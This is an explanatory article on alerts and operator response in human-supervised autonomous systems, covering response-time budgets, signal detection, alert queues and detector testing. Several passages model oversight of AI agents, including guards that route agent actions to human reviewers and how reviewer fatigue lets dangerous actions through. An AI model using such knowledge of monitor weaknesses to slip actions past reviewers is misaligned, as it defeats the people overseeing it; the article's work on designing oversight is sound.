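# Anomaly alerts and operator response in human-on-the-loop autonomous systems

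## Human-on-the-loop supervision and the path from anomaly to response

A human-on-the-loop system acts without waiting for approval while a person supervises it and can intervene. Delivery drones, driverless taxis, ships, factory robots, chemical plants and software agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) can work this way. The person supervising is the operator, whatever their job title. Operators can rarely follow everything a system does, and many supervise several systems at once, so they depend on alerts, which include alarms, pages, requests for help and any other signals meant to draw their attention to an anomaly. An anomaly is a fault, an unfamiliar situation or an unauthorised action that the system should not handle without human attention.

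### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these terms is a control loop, in which a system measures its surroundings, acts on them, and measures again. With a human in the loop, the cycle stops at some point until a person gives a command, as when a coding agent waits for approval before running each command. With a human on the loop, the cycle runs by itself while a person supervises. A parcel drone, for example, flies its route while an operator watches and can order it to land. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the cycle. A car's airbag works this way, inflating too quickly for anyone to intervene.

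Engineers studied on-the-loop supervision for decades under the name supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, did much of the early work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including semiautonomous ones under human supervision. Under the strict definition in Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns something to use in the next plan. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open"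 to stop the doors closing.

Sheridan and Hennessy also recognized that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, so ideally the system alerts the supervisor to failures and other conditions that need attention.

The "on the loop" wording spread through military writing. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) equated supervisory control with "man on the loop" and predicted that people would increasingly monitor the execution of certain decisions instead of making them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons as in, on or out of the loop. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no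 human input. The Pentagon's term for an on-the-loop weapon is "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", as noted in *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision was so limited that the weapons were in effect out-of-the-loop. This qualification applies well beyond weapons, since a stop button is of little use if the harm is over before the operator can press it.

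The terms have since spread to AI systems in general. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) use "on-the-loop" for supervision in which a person oversees a system that can usually keep working without intervention. Researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who is still formally in charge but has lost track of what the automation is doing. Here, the phrase always means that nobody supervises the system.

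### From the start of an anomaly to the end of the response

In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone is flying over a suburb at a height of 60 metres when one of its battery cells starts to fail. The operator, in a control room, is also supervising several other drones.

| Clock (seconds) | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The anomaly begins | A battery cell starts to fail |
| 8 | The system detects it | Software on board finds the voltage too low for the load |
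| 9 | The alert appears | A tone sounds and the drone's icon turns red |
| 13 | The operator notices | She looks up from another drone's map |
| 20 | She understands | The battery is draining fast and the drone cannot get home |
| 27 | She decides | An empty sports field is safer than the nearer car park |
| 31 | She acts | She confirms the landing order |
| 55 | The action takes effect | The drone is on the ground |

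The detection delay, from the start of the anomaly to the alert, is 9 seconds. The response time, from the alert to the operator's corrective action, is 22 seconds. Whether the total of 31 seconds is fast enough depends on the battery. If the battery can keep the drone in the air for 70 seconds, and flying to the field and descending takes 24 of those, the operator has to act by second 46. Those 46 seconds are the time budget, which is the time from the start of an anomaly to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. The operator acted with 15 seconds to spare. If the software had taken 16 seconds longer to detect the fault, she would have acted one second too late, even with the same response time.

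Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, divide the same period differently. Starting from the triggering condition, they compare the time until the hazardous event (70 seconds for the drone) with the time until the operator and machine have averted it (55 seconds), which again leaves a margin of 15 seconds. They also count the machine's own reaction, such as braking time, as part of "response time", so response times from different studies may not include the same things.

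If nobody responds, the system needs a fallback, an action it takes by itself, such as stopping or pausing. The drone might start an automatic landing at second 40, at the nearest site on its map. The designers would rather have the operator choose the site, because the nearest one could be the car park, with people in it. The fallback also has to fit within the time budget. If it starts only when an alert goes unanswered, it does nothing about an anomaly that never set off an alert.

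### Right and wrong alerts, and what operators make of them

A detector is the part of a system that decides whether to raise an alert. If a drone's battery is failing, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the battery is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct silence. Designers can usually reduce misses by making the detector more sensitive, but this increases false alarms. The share of alerts that are real, called their predictive value, also depends on how rare the anomaly is.

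Operators adapt to the errors their detector makes. Compliance is an operator's tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency to assume that all is well when no alert sounds. One can weaken without the other. After a week of false battery warnings, the drone operator may check the voltage graph before acting on an alert, which adds seconds to every response, including her response to a real failure. She may still assume that the drone is healthy when no alert sounds. A missed battery failure would more likely weaken that assumption, and she might start checking voltages on her own, with less attention left for everything else.

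More compliance is not always better, because an operator who lands a drone at every alert will land many healthy drones. Ideally, compliance and reliance would match how good the detector is, but there is no guarantee that they will. Sheridan and Hennessy argued that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is, and that a distrustful operator may spend much extra time checking low-level functions.

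### Different alerts need different responses

A takeover request is an alert asking the operator to assume direct control within a limited time. The standard example is Level 3 driving automation, as defined by SAE, the engineering body whose levels most of the industry uses. At Level 3, the driver must retake control when the system asks, for instance after a malfunction or when the road no longer meets the conditions the system needs. At Level 4, the driver never has to retake control, as Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) explains. A takeover is hard because the driver has to understand the whole situation (speed, lane, nearby traffic) within seconds, perhaps after many minutes of doing something else.

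An assistance request needs much less from the operator. The system sends a person a question and uses the answer while staying in control. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, gives the example of a truck that might need help with an unusual road closure. Aurora's remote specialists can give information and advice but cannot drive the truck. If none of them answers, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can also take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

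Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to specific requests. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio is not enough to work out how busy they are, and all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their staff step in.

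An operator who watches the drone's map may spot a fault that the software missed. An assistant who sees nothing until a request arrives cannot help if a car misreads a situation and doesn't ask. The assistant's reliance on the software is part of the job design and has little to do with attitude. Assistants can also give wrong answers. The companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

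In a refinery or power station, an alarm typically sounds when one measured value, such as the pressure in a vessel, crosses a limit. The operator must then work out the cause, and one fault can push many values over their limits at once. Automatic protection often covers the fastest and worst cases. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities triggered the emergency safeguards electronically, and people handled the follow-up and the less threatening failures. The plant operator's task is therefore mostly diagnosis, and a quick but wrong action can make things worse.

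Software monitors page an on-call engineer by sending a message to her phone. She may be asleep or at dinner, so her response time includes getting to a computer. With AI agents, the anomaly may be an action nobody authorised, such as copying a confidential file, and the engineer has to judge whether the agent had a good reason. The detector may also be an AI model. Gipiškis and colleagues list weaker AI systems and rule-based programs among the possible supervisors, with humans occasionally reviewing the AI supervisors. Unless the monitor pauses the agent, the agent can take many more actions before the engineer reads the page.

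### Why separate scores do not add up

Suppose a bench test shows that a drone's software detects 95% of failing batteries, and a simulator study shows that operators respond to battery alerts in 22 seconds on average. These results would not establish that the software and operators together will save about 95% of drones with failing batteries.

A good detector score and a fast average response may not ensure that the operator acts in time. Many detector scores ignore time, so an alert at second 40 counts as a hit just as one at second 9 does, even though it leaves the operator only 6 seconds to respond. Averages also hide the slow cases, and slow detections may well coincide with slow responses. A storm, for example, could blur the voltage readings and fill the operator's screen with other alerts at the same time. The 22-second response time also depends on compliance. It came from people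 who had no reason to doubt the alert, and frequent false alarms in service will give operators a reason.

They probably also expected something to go wrong. Sherry and Bashatah make this complaint about aircraft certification. A test pilot knows exactly which fault is coming, unlike a pilot on a routine flight, who expects none. US flight-test guidance has test pilots wait before responding to a malfunction, to simulate an ordinary pilot's delay. It assumes 1 second to detect the problem and 3 seconds to react. The 3-second figure dates back to a 1968 circular, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

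They propose instead comparing the time the operator needs with the time available, over a range of circumstances, and counting how often the operator finishes too late. They suggest a limit of 0.1% of cases. Their analysis of road crashes shows why both times matter. Of ten rear-end collisions with usable data, they judged that the driver could have avoided three by braking harder. In the other seven, no intervention was feasible because stopping in time would have required a deceleration of more than 0.7 g. Quicker reactions alone would have done little for those seven drivers. Ten crashes is a small sample, and it excludes every case where the driver responded in time.

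An alert that looks helpful may not improve the result. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones over a wildfire. In half the trials, a software assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response once the score reached 50. In the other half, the pilots had to recognise a fast-draining battery or worsening visibility themselves. The researchers measured response time from the start of the problem to the pilot's command, so it covered both the software and the pilot. They found no significant difference in performance, workload, situational awareness or trust, although the pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant. A poor detector is an unlikely explanation, since the risk updates followed a script.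 But the study was exploratory, and with ten pilots it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Few studies cover the whole chain from anomaly to response. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, tests of detectors alone, experiments with operators, routine operating records, accident reports and acceptance tests, each of which covers some steps much better than others.

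## What models predict about alarms, response time and workload

Mathematical models can combine steps that experiments usually test separately. With a few assumptions about the detector, the operator and the time available, engineers can calculate how often the whole chain should fail, though only observation can show whether the assumptions are true. The models in this section cover the quality of alerts (signal detection theory), the time left for a response, and the operator's workload. The worked examples use invented numbers, and most involve drones like the one with the failing battery.

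### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

In signal detection theory, a detector reduces the evidence from its sensors to one score, such as how far a battery's voltage has dropped below the normal level for its load. It raises an alert whenever the score passes a threshold. Failing batteries tend to score higher than healthy ones, but noise makes the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

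The simplest version of the theory gives both groups bell-shaped distributions of equal width. The detector's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Engineers can work it out from two test results:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of anomalies that set off an alert, and F is the share of normal periods that do. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 99% becomes 2.33 and 1% becomes −2.33. A detector that catches 99% of anomalies and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal periods has a d′ of 2.33 − (−2.33), or about 4.7.

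Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms but does not change d′. Only better evidence, such as a second sensor or more readings, can reduce both kinds of error.

What the operator experiences also depends on the base rate, which is the share of periods that contain an anomaly. Bayes' rule combines the base rate, p, with the two test results:

predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

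Suppose the detector checks each drone once a minute, and the battery is failing in 0.1% of those checks. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a failing battery, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 involve a healthy battery, and 1% of those, or 999, set off a false alarm. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, about 9%, are real. The next table shows the same detector at four thresholds.

| False alarms per healthy check | Failures caught (of 100) | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
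|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | nearly 100 | fewer than 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 6 | 100 | just under half |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

An operator who wants most alerts to be real has to accept quite a few missed failures, even with a detector this good.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that only a small proportion of the collision warnings given to drivers would be true, because collisions are so rare. This would be the case even though radar was already cheap and reliable, and some alarm systems combined high detection rates with low false-alarm rates. The same problem occurs in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of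 daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack.

A low false-alarm rate per period can also produce many false alarms, because a day contains so many periods. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that uses sound to warn of road hazards that cameras cannot see. Its designers looked for the threshold that would catch the most hazards while keeping false alarms within a set limit. A limit of 1% of time windows led to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and 5% led to 262. These figures are rough, since the recordings held only about six minutes of hazard-free driving and the rate of 58 per hour came from six actual alarms, but no driver would tolerate anything close to one false alarm a minute.

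### Choosing a threshold by cost

Instead of fixing a limit on false alarms, engineers can put a price on each kind of error. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which concerns security operations centres, gives the rule. The detector should alert when the probability of an anomaly is at least

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a battery failure is 500 times as bad as landing a healthy drone, t is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the detector should alert even when the battery is very probably fine. The 1% setting then has the lowest expected loss of the four in the table, although 91% of its alerts are false, so a low predictive value is not always a design mistake. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the 0.1% setting has the lowest expected loss.

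The rule needs accurate probabilities, which many detectors do not provide. It also assigns the same penalty to every false alarm, although the five-hundredth may do far more harm than the first because the operator may have stopped taking alerts seriously by then.

### Tuning the detector and the operator together

Usually, an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person then examines the data and confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this arrangement in control rooms, flight decks and automated factories. They modelled the person and the monitor as two noisy observers whose errors partly coincide. Designers usually chose the alert threshold that gave the monitor alone its best combination of detections and false alarms, but in the model this threshold was not the best one for the monitor and person together.

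In the drone example, suppose an unnecessary landing counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed failure as a loss of 50. If the drones landed by themselves at every alert, the total loss per 100,000 checks would be about 400 units with the 0.1% setting and about 1,050 with the 1% setting. Now suppose the operator looks at the voltage graph before each landing and rejects 95% of the false alarms, but also mistakenly rejects 2% of the real ones. The looser 1% setting is then better, because its loss drops to about 200. The loss with the 0.1% setting stays at about 400, because preventing 95 unnecessary landings reduces it about as much as wrongly dismissing two failures increases it.

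But the looser setting also sends her 1,098 alerts instead of 194. If the false alarms lead her to dismiss 10% of the real alerts, the cost rises to about 600, and the stricter setting is better again. Testing the detector alone is therefore not enough to choose between the two settings. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the monitor to suit the operator's workload.

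An ideal operator would also adjust how much evidence she requires depending on whether the detector gave an alert or stayed silent. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the mathematics for the case where both kinds of error are equally bad. The operator should act only if her own evidence favours an anomaly by more than (1 − q)/q to 1, where q is the probability of an anomaly given the detector's latest output. With the 1% setting, q is 9% after an alert, so she needs evidence of about 10 to 1. After a silence she needs nearly 100,000 to 1. An operator who barely looks at the graphs while the detector is silent may therefore be behaving sensibly, but she will catch almost none of the anomalies it misses.

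The same calculation gives a ceiling on what the pair can achieve. In an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar (2021), the best joint sensitivity is

d′(pair) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(detector)² − 0.3 × d′(operator) × d′(detector))

An operator with a d′ of 2 and a detector with a d′ of 3 could reach about 3.35 together, only a little better than the detector alone. But in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) found that real pairs did worse than the detector alone with one type of alarm. Real operators also may not keep adjusting their standard. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang tested 41 people, many of whom ended up following the alarm nearly always or nearly never.

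The operator matters most when the detector breaks down. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the chance of missing an error at a fixed false-alarm rate is

miss probability = Φ(a − b√I)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point, a depends on the permitted false-alarm rate (2.33 for 1%), b is the size of the error, and I is the total precision of the evidence. This precision is the sum of baseline evidence, the person's contribution (her skill multiplied by the number of steps she inspects) and the automatic checker's contribution.

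If b is 1 and the three parts are 1, 8 (the operator's contribution) and 7 (the checker's), the total is 16 and the pair misses 5% of errors. If the checker fails, the total falls to 9 and the operator misses 25%. If years of relying on the checker have cut the operator's contribution from 8 to 3, the pair misses 16% while the checker works, and the operator misses 63% when it fails. Adding the parts assumes that they are independent. If the operator and the checker tend to overlook the same errors, a possibility Sorkin and Woods allowed for, the pair will do worse than the sum implies.

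The main weakness of signal detection theory, as engineers normally apply it, is that it treats the base rate as fixed, even though operators change it. An operator who retires ageing batteries early might halve the number of failures in flight, and the predictive value of the 1% setting would then fall from 9% to about 5% with no change in the detector. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* analyses this effect for yes-or-no warnings and demonstrates it in an experiment on industrial process control. A detector that seems useful with novices may therefore become a nuisance to experts. The basic theory also does not account for time.

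### Fitting the response into the time budget

The second model is a subtraction. An operator responds in time if

detection delay + response time ≤ time budget

If all three were constant, there would be little more to say. But response times vary a lot, and they vary lopsidedly. Nobody responds in less than zero seconds, while a distracted or puzzled operator can take many times longer than usual. A common way to represent this is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve. It has two parameters: the median, and a spread called sigma. The share of responses that come too late is

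share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time left / median) / sigma)

where the time left is the time budget minus the detection delay.

Suppose the time budget is 8 seconds, the median response time is 3 seconds and sigma is 0.6. If the alert appeared the instant the anomaly began, about 5% of responses would be too late. With a detection delay of 3 seconds, the operator has 5 seconds left, and about 20% of responses are too late. The system would still pass a check based only on averages, because the mean response time of 3.6 seconds plus the 3-second delay is 6.6 seconds, comfortably within the budget.

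This operator would need about 19 seconds after the alert, more than six times her median response time, to keep late responses within the 0.1% limit that Sherry and Bashatah suggested for aircraft.

An operator who is slower on average can still be late less often. Suppose a colleague has a median response time of 4 seconds but is much more consistent, with a sigma of 0.3. With 8 seconds left, he is late about 1% of the time, compared with 5% for her. With 5 seconds left, he is late 23% of the time, compared with 20% for her. Comparing their average response times would favour her in both cases.

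The detection delay also varies. If it is 1 second half the time and 5 seconds the other half, the average is still 3 seconds, but the share of late responses rises from 20% to 29%. If the same conditions slow both the software and the operator, so that the median response time is 4 seconds after slow alerts and 2.25 seconds after fast ones, the share rises to about 36%.

The designer can shorten the delay by letting the detector alert on weaker evidence, but this raises the number of false alarms. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for forward-collision warnings. An earlier warning makes the driver more likely to avoid the hazard, but it is also more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the hazard would have gone away by itself.

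If the designer holds the false-alarm rate fixed, a detector that decides sooner misses more anomalies. Suppose the detector takes one reading per second, a single reading has a d′ of 2, and sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of readings. The detector decides once, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The time budget is again 8 seconds, and the operator is the one with the 3-second median.

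| Seconds before the detector decides | Anomalies missed | Time left for the operator | Late responses to alerts | Anomalies not handled in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 7 s | 8% | 66% |
| 2 | 31% | 6 s | 12% | 39% |
| 3 | 13% | 5 s | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 4 s | 32% | 35% |
| 5 | 2% | 3 s | 50% | 51% |

Waiting 5 seconds is far from the best choice for the system as a whole, although it would score best on a bench test that counted only misses and false alarms. Even the best choice fails 30% of the time, so a system like this needs a fallback that does not depend on the operator.

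This model's main weakness is that it depends on the slow tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to measure. With 8 seconds left, changing sigma from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the share of late responses from 2.5% to 8%. An experiment with 20 people could not reliably distinguish these rates, because they differ by about one person. The log-normal curve also implies that every operator eventually responds. If 2% of operators never notice the alert, perhaps because they have left the room, 2% of anomalies go unanswered however long the time budget is. The model also covers only whether the operator acted in time, so a drone's prompt landing on a busy road counts as a success.

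### Alerts waiting in a queue

So far the operator has been free when the alert arrives. One who supervises many machines may still be dealing with the previous alert, or with several. Queueing theory, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait when alerts arrive at random:

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of alerts arriving per minute, μ is the number one operator can handle per minute, c is the number of operators, and P is the probability that an alert has to wait. With one operator, P is the share of time she is busy, λ/μ. If she takes 30 seconds per alert on average, μ is 2.

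| Alerts per minute | Share of time busy | Mean wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | grows without limit |

Between the first row and the third, the number of alerts rises by 80% and the wait becomes nine times as long. In theory, an operator who is idle half the time could take on nearly twice as many machines, but her alerts would then wait for minutes.

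Most of those alerts may be false. With the 1% setting from the battery example, 91 drones would produce about one alert a minute, and 164 drones would produce 1.8. The operator would spend more than nine-tenths of their working time on healthy drones while alerts about real failures waited in the queue. A second operator sharing the 164 drones would cut the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to about 8 seconds. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% would shorten the queue even more, but the detector would miss more real failures.

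Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, turned this formula into a staffing condition for AI agents. SARC is a proposed framework for building legal and company rules into an agent's software, so that certain actions go to a person for a decision. The mean wait must be shorter than the action's "reversibility window", the period in which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer, the company has to hire more operators, change the rules that decide which actions need review, or block that type of action. Besanson also requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can get to it within the window. Allowing it by default would remove review when operators are busiest.

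In Besanson's example, an agent that wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more must wait for a manager's approval, and the order is refused if no decision comes within 600 seconds. For the operator who gets 1.8 alerts a minute, the mean wait is 270 seconds, well below the 600-second window, so the condition holds easily. But if every order stayed in the queue, about 12% would wait longer than 600 seconds, so about that share of large orders would be refused because nobody looked at them in time. A stricter condition would limit the share of waits that exceed the window and would also count the time the operator needs to make the decision.

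Strictly speaking, the manager in this example is in the loop, because the order does not go out until she decides. If the agent acted first and she could only reverse it afterwards, the time left to reverse it would be running out while the alert sat in the queue, so a long wait would cause harm instead of delay.

The queue formula's main weakness is its assumption that alerts arrive independently. Alerts often have a common cause, as when a blackout in San Francisco led many driverless cars to send help requests at once. Staffing for the average alert rate does little to prevent the delays these bursts cause. If 20 alerts arrive together and one operator takes exactly 30 seconds over each, the last one waits nine and a half minutes, even if she was idle beforehand. She would get to only five within a 2-minute limit.

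People also change their pace, which the basic formula leaves out. In *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013) modelled an operator who examines evidence collected by a surveillance drone. The longer she studies an item, the more likely she is to judge it correctly, but the items queued behind it wait longer. Their software recommends how long to spend on each item by weighing the value of a correct decision against the harm from delay.

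In their model, the operator's evidence drifts towards the right answer with random noise. If she has no initial bias, the chance of a correct decision after t seconds is Φ(k√t), where k is the strength of the drift relative to the noise. If k is 0.3, she is right 95% of the time when she spends 30 seconds on each alert, and 88% of the time when she spends 15. If she gets 1.8 alerts a minute, the faster pace cuts the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to 12 seconds but raises her error rate from 5% to 12%. Whether the shorter wait is worth the extra errors depends on how quickly the harm develops. It probably is for a failing battery, but probably not for a purchase order with a 10-minute window.

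Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, computed which robot an operator should attend to next during a simulated search of a building. They assumed that changing the order of attention would not affect other factors, such as how long each interaction took and how the robots performed when left alone. They concluded that small changes in the operator or the surroundings could make the predictions much less accurate, so software should suggest where to look and leave the decision to the operator. Operators may also overload themselves. When 16 volunteers supervised the robots, most of those with eight sent out more than they could manage, although they could have left some idle.

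### A reviewer who gets tired

When alerts queue, too many of them delay the operator's response. They may also make her careless, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this effect for AI coding agents. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The test set had 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as to be blocked.

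Turan first assumed that the reviewer was perfect. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for an unnecessary review. Under these penalties, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer, because the guard could not catch every dangerous action without also flagging nearly all the safe ones.

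Turan then let the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the probability that she correctly stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before her reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, she is 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews. Her reliability then drops by 2 percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. If the guard sends her all 125 actions, she approves four out of five dangerous ones among roughly the last 60.

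| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that pass at this share | Dangerous actions that pass if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when she saw all of them. When the guard sends her fewer actions, it wrongly allows some dangerous ones, but she is less tired when she reviews the ones she sees.

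This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and as Turan states, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the curve were flat, the reviewer would stay perfect, and sending her everything would let nothing through. The curve is also quite severe. It has no recovery, so breaks make no difference, and its floor of 20% means that a tired reviewer is barely reading. But real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, which would raise all the percentages.

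People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous, so a guard that seems too cautious to one person may seem about right to another. Turan's labels were one person's judgement, and when three AI personas labelled the same 125 actions, they agreed only moderately.

More review could plausibly make a system less safe, and the model shows how. But the model is not evidence that 64% is the right share for any real team. Finding the right share would require measuring how reliability changes over a shift of real reviews, which Turan lists as the next step.

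## Tests of anomaly detectors without an operator

Engineers can test an anomaly detector by running it on both anomalies and normal operation, then comparing its alerts with what happened. These tests are easy to repeat because they don't need an operator, but the scores depend heavily on which anomalies the testers choose and how they count alerts.

### Where the anomalies come from

Real anomalies are rare, so testers usually have to make or collect them. In fault injection, testers cause the fault on purpose. For the delivery drone, they could feed the software a falling cell voltage, freeze a sensor at its last reading, or cut power to one motor, in a simulator or on a real drone on a test bench. Because they choose when the fault starts, they can measure the detection delay exactly. Researchers made SWaT, a widely used set of test recordings, by attacking a small water-treatment plant.

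Testers may inject a fault at full strength, while a natural fault can develop gradually, as when a battery weakens over weeks. The difference matters for detectors that keep updating their estimate of normal operation. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot with a "digital twin", a simulation that receives the same commands as the robot. The software raises an alert when the two differ by a statistically unusual amount. While the operator confirms that all is well, the software also updates its estimate of the usual difference, so that a slowly changing current does not cause false alarms. But it might come to treat a slowly clogging thruster as normal in the same way, and a test with only sudden faults would not reveal this.

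Testers can also replay recordings of real operations that went wrong. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, replayed seven drone flights over wild animals, including zebras and giraffes, which may flee if a drone disturbs them. Their software estimates the share of animals with their heads up, a sign of vigilance, and alerts the pilot if that share stays above a threshold (30% in this test) for three video frames in a row. The anomalies in a replay are real, but an alert cannot change the recorded flight, so testers cannot learn whether it would have helped.

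A third source is unfamiliar input, such as a new task or strange lighting, which tests whether the detector can recognise more than a list of known faults. But unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) points out that general-purpose robots often meet new tasks, and that a detector should not treat every one as a failure.

Some hazards are too dangerous to stage, so testers simulate them, for example by editing a fire into a photograph. The edited fire may be easier to spot than a real one.

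### One test from start to finish

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of a camera monitor for autonomous boats.

The researchers made ten anomalies by editing photographs taken on the water to add things like a burning dock, sheets of ice and floating containers. They used 1,100 unedited images from the same collection to represent normal operation. The monitor used 1,000 of these as its examples of normal scenes, and the other 100 went into the test.

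The monitor uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to describe the scene in one sentence. Another model turns the sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The anomaly score is 1 minus the similarity between this list and the closest of the 1,000 normal ones.

To set the threshold, the researchers scored each of 1,000 normal images against the other 999 and chose the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed, which was 0.2375. In the test that followed, the monitor flagged all ten anomalies and about 4 of the 100 normal images.

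The monitor caught all ten anomalies, but ten is a very small sample. A monitor that catches only 75% of such scenes would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The normal test images also came from the same collection as the monitor's examples, so an unfamiliar harbour could well cause more false alarms.

The false-alarm rate of 4% is also per image. The monitor handles one image every one or two seconds, so it would flag between 70 and 140 images in each hour of uneventful sailing. Successive images look alike, so the flags would probably group into fewer alarms, but a test on separate photographs cannot show how many.

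### What each score hides

Many studies report the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal cases flagged at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because it covers all thresholds, the area does not show how the detector performs at the one the operator uses. It also does not account for how rare anomalies are. The drone battery detector with a d′ of 4.7 has an area above 0.999, but 91% of its alerts were false at the 1% setting.

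Precision is the predictive value in the test data, and recall is the share of anomalies that set off an alert. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on the proportion of test cases that are anomalies. The boat monitor's precision was 71% (10 out of about 14 alerts were correct), but it would be about 2% if only one image in 1,000 showed an anomaly. When anomalies are common, even a useless detector can get a high F1. If 70% of the test cases are failures, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.82.

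The number of false alarms per operating hour is closer to what an operator experiences, but measuring it takes many hours of normal operation. After 300 hours without a false alarm, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below one per 100 hours. The hourly average also does not show whether false alarms come in bunches, and it does not count missed anomalies.

Measuring detection delay requires a start time for each anomaly. The start time is easy to set for an injected fault but debatable when a robot gradually loses its grip on a cup. Averaging the delay over detected anomalies leaves out the missed ones, so a detector that catches only obvious failures can look faster than one that also catches difficult ones. Gu and colleagues avoid this by counting a missed failure as if it had been flagged at the end of the run. Even so, a detector that flags every run immediately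 has no delay, so the delay means little without the false-alarm rate.

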